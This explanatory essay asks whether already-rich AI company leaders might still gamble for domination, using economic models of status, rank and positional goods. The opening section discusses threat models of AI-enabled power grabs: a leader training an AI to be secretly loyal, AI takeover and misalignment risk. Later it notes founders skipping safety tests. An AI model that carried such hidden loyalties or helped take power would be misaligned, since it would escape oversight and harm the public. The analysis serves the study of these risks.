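# Status and Rank as Motives of AI Company Leaders Who Are Already Rich

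## Positional goods, status and the argument that rich founders have little left to gain

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are competing to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A few founders and chief executives direct this work, and some researchers worry that one of them could use the technology to take power that nobody had granted them. A common reply is that these people are already rich and would be foolish to risk what they have. Economists and philosophers have long studied why people who have plenty keep competing. Much of what they have found concerns status, which is respect, admiration and voluntary deference from other people, and rank, which is a person's place in an ordering of rivals.

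The reassuring reply is known here as the satiation argument. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. The leaders of the main AI companies are already very rich.
2. More wealth would add almost nothing to their wellbeing.
3. Wealth is what they want.
4. A bid for domination would put everything they have at risk.
5. So they will not attempt one.

Published estimates support the claim that the leaders are rich. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Forbes estimates of $3.7 billion each for six co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and expected the figures to rise with the company's valuation. A month later, another Fortune (2026) article reported that US technology billionaires had gained about $550 billion in net worth during 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the six other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave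 $740 million of a $3.7 billion fortune.

The claim that more wealth would add almost nothing depends on the diminishing marginal utility of wealth, which means that each further dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before. Suppose that wellbeing rises by one point whenever wealth grows tenfold. Someone who goes from $40,000 to $400,000 gains a point. Someone who already has $4 billion gains about 0.00004 of a point from the same $360,000, and would need another $36 billion to gain a whole point. Losing all but $40,000 would lower the billionaire's wellbeing by five points. A gamble between ten times the fortune and $40,000 is therefore worth taking only if the chance of winning is better than five in six. This scale is an assumption, but a mild one, because it implies that more wealth always adds some wellbeing. If wellbeing stopped rising above some fortune, the gamble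 would be even less attractive.

Versions of this reasoning have appeared in writing about AI for over a decade. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that a human group with a large enough technological lead to dominate the world would be less likely than an AI to do so. A reader of that post linked the view to risk aversion. If the United States had faced even odds of global supremacy and destruction when it alone had atomic bombs, it would probably have declined the gamble, whereas an AI indifferent to risk might accept.

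Daniel Filan raised a similar point about company heads in AXRP's episode 46 (2025), an interview with Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to stage coups. Filan imagined a leader who has trained an AI to be secretly loyal to that leader and is 95% sure that it has no hidden aims of its own. He suggested that heads of AI companies seem to have "relatively cushy lives", so a one-in-twenty chance of causing an AI takeover ought to deter them. Davidson doubted this, because a company that releases a powerful AI has already accepted some risk, perhaps 5% or 0.5%, that it is misaligned (has aims its makers did not intend), and training in a secret loyalty need not add much. He granted that a plotter would probably want to spread the AI faster than rival companies spread theirs, which would give leaders who take misalignment seriously a reason to hold back. The exchange only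 partly supports the premise about risk. A failed bid would leave a leader much worse off, but the leader may think failure unlikely, or think the extra danger small compared with the dangers the company already runs.

The argument's weakest premise is that these leaders want wealth. If they are gambling for something else, the conclusion does not follow, even if the other premises are all true. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence (2014)* warned that AI would tempt business and political leaders with power as well as wealth, at a time when some people already owned a million times the average. *Keep the Future Human (2023)* goes further and holds that companies and nations are pursuing the power to control who gets access to the most capable AI, as well as the benefits of the technology. Neither work offers evidence about any particular leader, but they do show that the premise needs its own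 argument, which cannot rest on the size of a leader's fortune.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with vast resources would put them to good use, states the argument more carefully. It says that self-interested wants usually run into diminishing returns quickly, and altruistic ones more slowly, but that it is coherent for a selfish want to keep growing with the means to satisfy it. Someone might want to own more and more galaxies as a collector wants stamps, with no natural stopping point. Someone might also want a bigger galactic art installation than a rival has. This is a want for a positional good, so the size needed to satisfy it increases whenever the rival builds a bigger one.

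### Three definitions of a positional good

The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it precisely, and economists and philosophers have since used it in different senses. The philosopher Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs what Hirsch meant in *What is a positional good?* and compares it with the two definitions most widely used today.

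Tyssedal reads Hirsch's positional goods as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and without a loss of quality. Ordinary scarcity differs because better technology can usually relieve it. Sometimes the limit is physical, as with paintings by an Old Master, since nobody can produce another. Sometimes wider ownership destroys the attraction, as with a status symbol that everyone has. Sometimes other users get in the way, as on a crowded road or at a once little-known beach resort that now draws many tourists. Hirsch called these goods positional because getting one depends on a person's position in the distribution of something else, usually income or wealth, but qualifications in the case of good jobs.

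Robert Frank, the economist who has done most to develop the idea, instead defines a positional good as one whose value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with other goods of the same kind. This definition doesn't require limited supply. Builders can put up any number of houses, but how large a house seems still depends on the houses around it. The comparison need not involve vanity either. Tyssedal gives the example of a pair of headphones that becomes less enjoyable once its owner has tried a better pair, even if nobody else ever sees either. Both definitions apply to the top places in any ranking, because the number of those places is, as Frank put it, "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic".

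Most philosophers follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who in 2006 defined positional goods as goods whose absolute value to the people who have them depends on those people's place in the distribution of the good. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence, which all help people compete against others. Brighouse and Swift concluded that taking such a good from those who have the most of it benefits, in some respect, those who have less.

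Tyssedal thinks this is a mistake, for a reason that applies to any race. Suppose ten people want three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the gaps in education shrink but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If everyone has only as much education as the least educated person, there are still three jobs, and employers must choose in some other way. Nobody can say in advance whom that will favour. People compete because the number of jobs is fixed, and education is a means of getting one. Likewise, giving every AI company equal computing power would change what decides the contest, perhaps a great deal, but still only one company could come first.

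Hirsch's and Frank's ideas both bear on founders. A broad definition can cover both by counting a good as positional if it cannot be plentiful for everyone, or if its value depends on how it compares with what others have. Tyssedal points out that, with a definition this broad, findings about one sort of positional good may not hold for another. Brighouse and Swift count health as positional because it helps people compete for jobs, yet people's spending on health follows the pattern of a good that is not positional in Frank's sense. Similarly, evidence that people compare their houses or salaries with their neighbours' does not show how far anyone will go for a prize when there is only one.

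### A beach, a house, a degree and a first place

The definitions give different answers for quite ordinary goods.

| | Hirsch: fixed or nearly fixed supply | Frank: value depends heavily on comparison | Brighouse and Swift: value depends on place in the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beach | Yes | No; the attraction is access to the sea | Hardly, unless it serves as a means to something else |
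| A large house | Only on the most sought-after sites | Yes | Partly, where a smaller house costs its owner self-respect or social inclusion |
| A university degree | Places at elite universities, yes; degrees in general, no | Yes | Yes, where employers rank applicants by education |
| Being first to build transformative AI | Yes; there is one first place | Yes | Yes, if the good is AI capability and first place is the top of its distribution |

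Tyssedal discusses beaches, houses and education but not AI, so the last row applies the definitions to a new case. It is the only row with a plain yes in the first two columns, and it would get one in the third with a small adjustment. Someone who rejected any one of the three definitions would still have to count first place as positional.

However, being first to build transformative AI is a different good from having it. The second company to build it, or even the tenth, may end up with a system just as capable as the first company's, and the technology would then spread much as electric motors did. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this is what usually happens. Small groups with a new technology tend to sell or lease it, because it is worth more when many people use it, and larger groups then overtake them. Christiano estimated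 in 2014 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The multiple shrinks as budgets grow, so at $100 billion it would be nearer a hundredfold. Being first might bring domination, or it might bring only a place in history and a few years of good sales.

*Positional Goods and the Size of Inequality (2018)* separates ordinal positional goods from cardinal ones. Roughly, only the order counts for an ordinal good, while the distance also counts for a cardinal one. The honour of having been first is close to purely ordinal, since a discoverer who gets there a day ahead receives all of it. Military or commercial advantage is cardinal, since rivals can make up a lead of a week far more easily than a lead of two years. So a founder who wants the honour has reason to rush even when the lead would be worthless in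 every other way, while one who wants the advantage has reason to care how large the lead is.

Hirsch also counted leadership posts as positional goods, since any organisation has few posts at the top. He thought sharing them did not fully solve the problem, because leading jointly is less enjoyable than leading alone. He called this "social congestion", by analogy with traffic, where each driver gets less out of a crowded road. In Tyssedal's account, this is an assumption about what people enjoy, not a measurement, and the fact that Anthropic has seven co-founders is some reason not to rely on it too heavily. But if it is true of even a few founders, they would lose something by agreeing to merge projects and lead them jointly, however generous the financial terms.

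*Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, a blog essay on the book, disputes that leadership is scarce in this way and complains that Hirsch saw positional goods everywhere. The essay agrees that there can only be 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, but argues that the number of companies and good jobs is not fixed. It adds that people can almost always opt out, since those who cannot afford Manhattan can live well in Minneapolis and nobody needs to own a Rembrandt to be happy.

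The complaint about breadth is fair for the wider economy but less useful for AI, where, as Fortune notes, a handful of companies in the United States and China dominate development. Leading one of those companies is a job at the very top, and the essay accepts that such jobs are positional. The point about opting out is good advice for most people but weaker as a prediction about founders, because the people now running the leading AI companies are those who entered this competition and stayed in it.

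Hirsch's position contradicts the satiation argument almost directly. According to the abstract of Hirsch (1976), *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, no amount of economic growth can satiate the desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions. Hirsch also claims that growth makes competition for such goods more important. The abstract is about whole societies, not billionaires, but the reasoning about satiation depends on the supply of these goods, and billionaires face the same fixed supply of first places as everyone else.

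Thorstein Veblen's *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) described conspicuous consumption, in which people buy things that others can see, such as yachts, and gain esteem for the wealth these suggest. Veblen's goods are a special case of Frank's positional goods, in which the comparison depends on other people's esteem and the goods therefore have to be visible. Frank's class also includes the headphones mentioned earlier and a good school, which gives a child an advantage whether or not anyone is impressed. A founder with a plain car and a modest house may therefore have no taste for Veblen's goods and still care very much about coming first.

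### Telling status, rank, power, control and wealth apart

As Tyssedal observes, high status is itself a positional good, in both Hirsch's sense and Frank's. Experiments suggest that the desire for it is a basic motive. Status tends to come with money, office and influence, so people easily confuse them. Here, power means the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others object, and control means the formal right to decide for an organisation, through votes, shares or office.

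Rank does not always bring status, power or money. Roald Amundsen's party reached the South Pole first, in December 1911, but for decades the British public most admired Robert Falcon Scott, who arrived a month later and died on the way back. A world champion at draughts has the highest rank in the game but almost no power, and quite possibly very little money. A founder can also have control without high rank, by holding most of the votes in a company that trails all its competitors.

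In November 2023, OpenAI's board had control without power. It had the formal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so, but he returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. A founder can also have control without owning much of a company's value, because some companies issue shares with extra votes that let the founder keep a majority. An heir living off bonds is rich but in charge of nothing, and may not be especially respected either. A head of government on an ordinary salary has power without a fortune. An owner whom the whole staff dislikes has control without status, and a secret police chief whom people obey out of fear has power without status.

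Because a person can want one of these things without the others, evidence about one is weak evidence about the rest. For example, the 80% pledge by Anthropic's founders gives some support to the view that more wealth means little to them. It is no evidence to an outsider of how much they care who builds transformative AI first, and on its own it does not show how much control they mean to keep. The differences also matter for conduct, because a person can seize power or cheat to the top of a ranking, but status, meaning deference that people give freely, is the one thing on the list that nobody can take by force.

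### What money can buy

Some positional goods are for sale. There is only one of any given Old Master, so when several people want it, an auction gives it to whoever is able and willing to pay the most. A bidder's wealth relative to the other bidders therefore matters, which is a problem for the premise that further wealth adds almost nothing. A collector with $4 billion doesn't need another billion for everyday purchases, but it may decide an auction against someone with $5 billion. The $360,000 example assumed that people spend money on consumption, of which they can have enough, but the amount needed to outbid a rival depends on how much the rival can and will bid.

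Other positional goods have owners who will not sell. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Most collectors are happy to sell, but museums and a few sentimental private owners refuse, so the multi-millionaire cannot complete the set at any price.

Having been first is out of reach for a different reason. It is a fact about the past, so nobody can sell it or give it away. A wealthy latecomer might buy the company that built transformative AI first, including its laboratories, staff and name. The purchase would transfer wealth and control, and very likely power, but the rank would stay with whoever had earned it.

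Money is far more useful before the race is over. It pays for computing power and engineers, and it lets a company go on making losses for longer than its competitors can. Brighouse and Swift had this kind of competitive resource in mind, whose value depends on how much rivals have. This may be partly why very rich people keep most of their wealth. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold around $16 trillion in total, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. If money had lost its use for them, one might expect them to give away more. The figure is hard to interpret because it covers billionaires of every kind, and much of their wealth is in company shares that carry votes. It is consistent with an undiminished desire for wealth, a wish to keep control, and inertia. A founder still in the race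 may also want the next billion for the computing power it buys.

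## Why a wish for rank can make large gambles worthwhile

Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, economists usually assume that people choose the option with the highest expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by probability. The satiation argument relies on a function whose only input is wealth. Adding rank as a second input can change which gambles are worth taking.

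### One gamble from four positions

A founder with $100 billion could take a gamble that would leave them with $1 trillion if it succeeded and $1 billion if it failed. If utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, each tenfold rise in wealth adds about 2.3 units. The earlier example of a $4 billion fortune used the same curve, but with units scaled so that a tenfold rise added one. Success would add 2.3 units, and failure would take away 4.6, because $1 billion is two tenfold steps below $100 billion. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is at least the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain, which here is 4.6 divided by 6.9, or about 67%.

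If extra wealth loses its value faster, the founder needs better odds. Suppose utility is minus one divided by wealth in billions of dollars. The founder's current utility is −0.01, and no fortune could raise it above zero. Success would add only 0.009, while failure would take away 0.99, so the gamble needs a success chance of about 99%. With either function, the founder should turn down the gamble at even odds, although its average result would be about $500 billion.

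We can now return to the logarithmic case and add a utility bonus of 5 for holding first place among rivals. This number is illustrative and isn't based on evidence about any founder. The bonus is large, since wealth would have to grow about 150-fold to add as much utility. Its effect depends on where the founder starts.

| Founder's position | Utility without the gamble | Utility after success | Utility after failure | Chance of success needed |
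|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not care about rank | 4.6 | 6.9 | 0 | 67% |
| Challenger who becomes first only by winning | 4.6 | 11.9 | 0 | 39% |
| Leader who stays first without gambling | 9.6 | 11.9 | 0 | 81% |
| Leader whom a rival will overtake without the gamble | 4.6 | 11.9 | 0 | 39% |

A wish for rank makes challengers more willing to gamble, because they could win the bonus, and secure leaders less willing, because they could lose it. A leader whom a rival is about to overtake will lose the bonus anyway, so that leader has the same reason to gamble as a challenger.

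Most real leaders are probably somewhere between sure to keep first place and sure to lose it. A leader who sees an even chance of losing first place without gambling would need about a 60% chance of winning to make the gamble worthwhile. The required chance also depends on how much the leader values first place. If it is worth only as much as a tenfold rise in wealth, the challenger needs a 50% chance and the secure leader needs 75%.

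A founder who broke the law to get ahead could go to prison as well as lose money if the gamble fails. If prison counts as a loss of another 5 units, the challenger's threshold rises from 39% to 57%, which is still well below the 81% that a founder with no interest in rank would need for the same gamble.

Satiation can even make a founder less cautious. If wealth above $1 billion added nothing, losing $99 billion would not make the founder worse off, and a challenger who cared about rank would take the original gamble at any odds. Satiation discourages the gamble only if failure would take away something the founder still values.

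### Passing other people and being passed

The prize for first place in the table is an assumption. Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, worked out what happens when everyone in a society cares about rank at every level of wealth. He started from an old puzzle about why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Diminishing marginal utility explains the insurance but not the tickets. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage suggested that each extra dollar adds less and less utility at low levels of wealth, more and more over a middle range, and less and less again above it. People in or near the middle range would accept some risks and insure against others. But Friedman and Savage had no good explanation for why the middle range would fall where their theory needed it in countries with very different levels of wealth.

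Rank supplies a reason. Robson gave the algebra in an earlier version, *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk* (1990). Everyone has the same utility function, U(w, N), where w is wealth and N is the share of the population with less wealth. With rank held fixed, each extra dollar adds less than the last. In the simplest case, utility is the sum of a wealth term and a rank term:

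V(w) = u(w) + θF(w)

Here F(w) is the share of people with less than w, and θ is the weight on rank. How the value of an extra dollar changes as wealth rises is then

V″(w) = u″(w) + θf′(w)

where f(w) is the density of people at each level of wealth. The first term is negative and makes people cautious. The second is positive wherever the crowd gets thicker as wealth rises. If it outweighs the first, a person will accept a fair bet, which is one that leaves average wealth unchanged.

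Suppose someone can bet $5,000 on a coin toss. Winning would move them ahead of 300 neighbours, and losing would put them behind 100 they now lead. On average they would gain 100 places and no money, so the bet is attractive to anyone who cares enough about rank.

Wealth distributions usually have one peak, with fewer and fewer people at each level above it. Above the peak, someone who gains a given sum overtakes fewer people than would overtake them if they lost it, so a wish for rank adds to caution. In Robson's simplest case, only people below the peak gamble, which excludes billionaires. The table gives a different result because it assigns the whole bonus to the top place, whereas Robson's case values every percentile equally. Robson's general formula adds a term that is positive if each step up in rank matters more than the one before, and this term can outweigh the effect of there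 being fewer people at each higher level of wealth. How much a wish for rank encourages a founder to gamble therefore depends on how much more they value first place than second.

Whether a large gamble is worthwhile also depends on how close the rivals are. Robson found that a nearly equal distribution of wealth is unstable when people care about rank, because a small win takes someone past almost everybody, so some people will always want to gamble. Founders who compare themselves with a handful of others probably don't care about their rank in the whole population, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a small group, where a challenger gains no extra status from a win too small to catch the leader.

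Anyone who rises in rank pushes somebody else down, and in Robson's model gamblers do not compensate the people they displace. Bets that suit everyone involved can therefore be inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement would leave everyone better off in expectation. Robson derived a tax to correct this and found that it tends to fall on poorer people's bets and subsidise richer people's.

### Close rivals and distant ones

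In Robson's simplest case, rank and wealth contribute separately to utility. *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status* (Becker, Murphy and Werning, 2003; final version 2005) instead assumes that high status makes money more useful, because it gives people access to clubs, friends and other things that cost money but are closed to everyone else. The other main assumption is that the supply of status positions is fixed. In most of the paper, people can buy these positions, either directly or by buying goods that signal status, such as diamonds and gold.

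In an invented example, two people have $100,000 to spend between them, and one will hold a high position and the other a low one. Each person's utility is the square root of their spending in thousands of dollars, doubled for whoever holds the high position. If they trade money for the high position until neither would rather be in the other's place, the one with the high position spends $20,000, the other spends $80,000, and each has a utility of 8.9. They could instead toss a coin, with the winner getting both the high position and the $80,000. The winner would have a utility of 17.9 and the loser 4.5, an average of 11.2. Both should prefer the coin toss, even though extra money would be less and less useful to each of them if their positions were fixed.

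Becker and colleagues show that if one of them starts somewhat richer, both still gamble for the same two prizes, with better odds for the richer person. Once that person is far enough ahead to have the winner's prize already, neither wants to gamble. This matches the difference between a challenger and a secure leader in the table, but for a different reason. The table's leader fears losing first place, while the person far ahead in this model has nothing more to gain from a fair bet.

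This gambling can itself create inequality. From a wide range of starting distributions of income, people gamble until they reach the same final one, so modest redistribution at the start does not change the result. Becker and colleagues suggest that richer people gamble by starting companies and choosing risky careers, which can have positive average returns, while poorer people buy lottery tickets, which lose money on average. A taste for such gambles might explain why start-ups are more common, and their returns lower, than one would expect if people simply disliked risk.

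A market for status describes first place in AI poorly, since nobody can buy the fact of having been first. Becker and colleagues also consider status that comes automatically from income rank, and again find that gambling leads to the same final distribution from many starting points. But the result is no longer efficient, as it was with a market, because every winner lowers the rank of others. This version is closer to a contest between founders. It is less clear whether first place makes money more useful to them. If an extra billion dollars does more for the leading company than for the one in fifth place, a challenger would accept even worse odds than those in the table, since the table's bonus is the same at every level of wealth.

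### A rank that depends on what rivals do

A secure leader in the table is secure only because the rivals' positions are fixed. *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) treats rank as the outcome of a game in which people divide their income between ordinary goods and one positional good. Their status is their rank in spending on the positional good, so what anyone gains by spending more on it depends on how much everyone else spends.

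Hopkins and Kornienko look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone. They found that in this equilibrium everyone spends more on visible goods than they would if status did not matter. Richer people still outspend poorer ones, so the extra spending changes nobody's rank, but anyone who cut back alone would fall behind. They also found that in a richer society almost everyone spends more on visible goods, and people at any given income are worse off than people with the same income in a poorer society.

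The model shows why it may be hard to remain a secure leader, but it is about spending and contains no gambles, so it can't show how much risk a founder would take. In the worked example, challengers' threshold for accepting the gamble is 39%. If the leader expects several of them to try, first place is no longer safe, and the leader's threshold starts to fall from 81% towards 39%. One founder's willingness to gamble can therefore make another more willing, even if neither has become greedier. Economists who study races between teams have modelled this kind of interaction directly.

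### Why the richest might gamble most

Many entrepreneurs keep most of their wealth in a single company, against textbook advice. Spreading the money over many companies would usually give a similar average return with less risk. Roussanov (2010), in *Diversification and Its Discontents*, asks whether status could explain the choice. In his model, status is a household's wealth divided by average household wealth. As a household gets richer, each extra dollar of consumption adds less utility, but each extra unit of relative wealth adds as much as before. Status is therefore a luxury that matters little to the poor and a great deal to the rich.

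A wish for rank makes the rich less averse to risk, because the part of utility that flattens out as wealth grows matters less to them. It also makes them prefer risks that other people do not share. A stock market boom raises everyone's wealth and leaves relative positions roughly unchanged, while an owner whose own company succeeds moves ahead of others. Roussanov calls the wish to move ahead "getting ahead of the Joneses".

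The formula for relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how strongly someone dislikes gambling a given share of their wealth, is

γ / (1 + η(W/W̄)^γ)

Here W is the household's wealth, W̄ is the average, γ measures how quickly consumption loses its appeal, and η is the weight on status. Roussanov illustrates the formula with γ = 10 and η = 1. A household with average wealth then has a risk aversion of 5, and one with twice the average has a risk aversion of about 0.01, so it is nearly indifferent to risk. The founder with $100 billion would be far above the average household even after failing, so in the one-period version of the model, the gamble is worth taking with only about a 10% chance of success. At that chance, the average outcome equals the founder's current wealth.

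This result depends almost entirely on whom the founder compares themselves with. If they compare themselves with other founders whose wealth averages $100 billion, the same formula and parameters make the gamble unacceptable unless success is virtually certain. This is because the model treats falling to a hundredth of the group's average as a catastrophe, however high that average is. Roussanov designed the model for American households, not for a few billionaires.

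The model fits some of the data on households well. Roussanov assumed that private companies have the same average return as public shares but that their returns are three times as volatile, and then compared the model with surveys of American wealth. As in the surveys, richer households in the model put more of their wealth into risky assets and concentrate more of it in a few of those assets. In a rival model, where people value absolute wealth for its own sake, the rich also take more risk, but they concentrate their wealth less as they get richer. In the data, about 67% of households in the top 1% were still there ten years later. The status model predicts 76%, and a standard model without status predicts 95%.

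The model overestimates how much of their wealth the richest people hold in risky assets. It predicts 98% for the top 1%, while the survey figure for shareholders in that group was 63%. A wish for rank is also only one of several explanations for concentrated wealth. Investors often want founders to keep large stakes as an incentive, and founders may be overconfident. A founder whose fortune consists of shares in one AI company may therefore have no unusual desire for rank.

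Roussanov's conclusion about the richest is nearly the opposite of the one from Robson's simplest case and from Becker and colleagues. The main reason is that someone in first place cannot rise any further in rank, but someone with twice as much wealth as everyone else can still aim for three times as much. This is the earlier distinction between ordinal and cardinal goods. A leader who only wants to be first therefore has reason to be cautious while the lead is safe, but one who wants to be as far ahead as possible may keep gambling.

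### Whether a wish for rank can explain anything at all

The disagreement between these models points to a general problem. *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences* (Postlewaite, 1997) explains why economists have been reluctant to include rank in utility functions, though most accept that people care about it. A modeller who can add any interest can explain any behaviour by supposing that the person wanted it, so the assumption that people pursue their own interests has content only if the modeller limits what those interests can be.

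A weakness of the worked gamble is that a large enough bonus could explain why a challenger accepted a 39% chance, or 20%, or 2%. The form of the rank term also matters. According to *Cardinal Sins?*, a paper on conspicuous consumption, people in models where only the order counts generally spend less on display as incomes become more unequal, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that people spend more when they have richer neighbours.

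However, one prediction holds for any bonus, which is that a challenger needs odds of at most 67% to accept the gamble and a secure leader needs at least 67%. A founder who cares only about money would need 67% in every position. Comparing challengers with secure leaders could therefore provide evidence against the wish for rank, whereas explaining a single reckless gamble afterwards provides very little evidence.

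Postlewaite thinks evolution may well have left humans wanting rank for its own sake, since high-ranking apes generally get more food and mates. But he doubts that evolution could have determined what the ranking is based on, because nobody could have inherited a wish for the most advanced university degree. He prefers to assume that people want ordinary things for themselves and their children, and to work out when rank would help them get those things.

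Postlewaite's main example is marriage. If wealthy people tend to marry each other and couples share what they have, a person who saves more than others can expect a richer partner. Such a person behaves as if they valued rank for its own sake, although they value only consumption. The same reasoning applies to other things that money alone does not buy, such as seats on charitable boards and invitations to the White House, for which Postlewaite says a large donation is probably necessary but not enough. This weakens the satiation argument in a different way, because someone who already has everything that shops sell may still want rank as a way to get these other things.

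Deriving the wish for rank in this way limits what it can explain. In *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth Into Economic Models*, Postlewaite, Mailath and Cole apply it to decisions about work. Someone whose pay alone is cut also drops in rank, while a cut in everyone's pay leaves the ranking unchanged, so people should respond differently to the two. The equivalent for AI companies would be that a founder takes larger gambles when only their company is short of chips than when all the companies are equally short.

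Roussanov and Savor's *Status, Marriage, and Managers' Attitudes to Risk* tested the idea that status matters because it helps people find partners. If so, unmarried chief executives should take more risk. Companies with single chief executives did have more volatile share prices and invest more aggressively, and the differences were smaller for older executives. Because single and married executives may differ in other ways, the paper also used differences between states' divorce laws to isolate the effect of marital status, and the results held. This is decent evidence that the rewards attached to status can affect how executives run companies. It is weaker evidence about founders of AI companies, for whom first place may bring quite different rewards.

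Those things include computing power, talented staff and influence over how governments regulate the technology. If founders want first place because it brings these, the bonus in the worked example would shrink whenever the second-place company could get nearly as much of them.

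## Whether abundance makes rank matter more

How much a founder values first place may also change as everyone gets richer. Fred Hirsch thought growth makes such prizes matter more because it satisfies people's other wants first. As Tyssedal explains, Hirsch divided the economy into a material economy and a positional economy. The material economy consists of goods and services whose output per hour of work can keep rising without loss of quality, while the positional economy consists of positional goods. Hirsch linked this division to a 1958 essay by Roy Harrod, who asked whether growth could ever satisfy everybody. Harrod distinguished "democratic wealth", which everyone could have one day, from "oligarchic wealth", such as a home in the most desirable part of New York, which most people could never have.

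Hirsch argued that families spend a growing share of their income on positional goods as they get richer. The supply of these goods cannot keep up with demand, so one of three things happens. Places with open access get crowded, as when each new suburb cuts the previous one off from the countryside. Goods that people own go to the highest bidder, at rising prices. For leadership jobs, employers screen applicants more strictly, and applicants study longer to get posts that once required less education. People often end up working harder for the same rewards. Hirsch concluded that as positional motives become more important, extra output does less to satisfy people's wants. If he is right, AI that made most things cheap would intensify competition for the rest.

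### Why status also gets more expensive

Brekke, Howarth and Nyborg (1998), in *Are there Social Limits to Growth?*, a Statistics Norway discussion paper, accept that consumption has diminishing marginal utility and that the total supply of status is fixed. But they show that Hirsch's conclusion doesn't follow, because status gets more expensive in a richer society, where people's rivals spend more.

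In their simplest model, utility depends on consumption, c, and on status, s, which is consumption divided by the average, c̄:

U = ln(c) + ln(s), where s = c/c̄

An extra unit of consumption adds 1/c to utility directly. It also raises status by 1/c̄, and an extra unit of status adds 1/s to utility. Everyone in the model is identical and consumes the same amount, so c equals c̄, s equals 1, and the contribution through status is also 1/c. The direct benefit and the status benefit are therefore each half of the added utility, however rich the society is. If everyone's consumption rises tenfold, an extra unit gives a tenth as much direct benefit. It also gives a tenth as much status, because it is now a tenth as large relative to the average.

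Brekke and colleagues then replace the logarithms with a more general curve:

U = (c^γ − 1)/γ + (s^γ − 1)/γ, where γ is less than 1

The direct contribution becomes c^(γ−1). The contribution through status is still 1/c, because s is still 1. The ratio of the first to the second is c^γ, which rises with consumption if γ is positive and falls if γ is negative. A positive γ means that consumption and status are good substitutes, so people settle for more comfort when status gets harder to get. A negative γ means that they are poor substitutes, and comfort does little to make up for low standing. The two cases differ greatly if consumption rises from 1 unit to 100.

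| Value of γ | Consumption and status are | Share of the benefit that comes through status, at 1 unit | At 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Good substitutes | 50% | 9% |
| 0 (logarithms) | In between | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | Poor substitutes | 50% | 99% |

People in this model cannot choose between consumption and status, because the same good provides both. Brekke and colleagues therefore add a good that brings only status. Their example is the potlatch of the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest. The anthropologist Franz Boas reported in 1897 that Kwakiutl chiefs burned blankets and canoes to outdo one another, and that a chief who could not soon destroy as much lost influence in the tribe. With logarithmic utility, the share of goods that people destroy depends only on the weights they give to status and consumption. If consumption has three times the weight, they destroy a quarter of their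 goods whether the tribe is rich or poor, so a richer tribe destroys more in total. With the general curve, the share rises with wealth if status and consumption are poor substitutes and falls if they are good ones.

The potlatch also shows that intense competition for status can arise in societies that are not affluent. Clothes mattered before modern wealth, too. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that English people would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes and linen shirts.

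This reply to Hirsch does not save the satiation argument. Because s stays at 1, the result depends on whether the direct value of extra consumption falls faster than 1/c. Anyone who thinks billionaires have had their fill of consumption assumes that it does. The steeper of the two utility curves in the earlier gamble, −1/wealth, corresponds to γ = −1, and on that curve nearly all the remaining value of extra spending comes through status.

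An extra dollar is worth little in the model because it buys little status among people who are all very rich. Status is worth as much as ever, but it takes more money to buy. A founder could lose interest in outspending rivals, because another $100 million on computing power makes little difference against companies that spend $100 billion. The same founder would still be just as eager to overtake them in ways that cost no money, such as skipping safety tests.

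### A machine that makes everything

Burning a blanket would impress nobody if everyone could get another one free. In a thought experiment from writing on the future of work, a machine can make every good and provide most services at no cost. At first only some people have the machine, and later everyone does.

In the early stage, whatever the machine makes gets cheaper, and everything else becomes more expensive by comparison. Concerts and schooling have already become more expensive in a similar way, because musicians and teachers can't raise their output as factories can, but their wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

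In the later stage, prices fall to zero and most goods stop working as status symbols. Prada trainers that cost €870 today would no longer set the wearer apart if anyone could have an identical pair. People who still wanted status would look for something that stayed scarce, such as human time, since each person has only 24 hours a day. They would therefore want goods and services that took somebody's time to produce. Some shirtmakers already cater to this desire by embroidering initials on machine-made shirts so that they look handmade. Paid work would survive, and so would some inequality, because some people's time would be in greater demand than others'.

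The economist Alex Imas makes a similar prediction about AI. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move to a "relational sector", where people pay partly for human involvement. Fortune (2026) describes two sets of experiments behind this view. In work by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a good when they learned that a random group of others couldn't buy it. Imas and Graelin Mandel then found that this premium shrank dramatically if AI had helped make the product, because people assumed that more copies could easily be made. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that proof of human involvement will become a luxury, in what it calls a "status games economy".

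The random exclusion is the most informative detail because it made the good more attractive without improving it or suggesting that its buyers had better taste. But paying extra for an exclusive product is very different from risking a company, or other people's safety, to come first.

The thought experiment works only if something remains scarce. If the machine could also copy people, human time would be plentiful too. But first place would still be scarce, since no machine could copy the fact of having been first.

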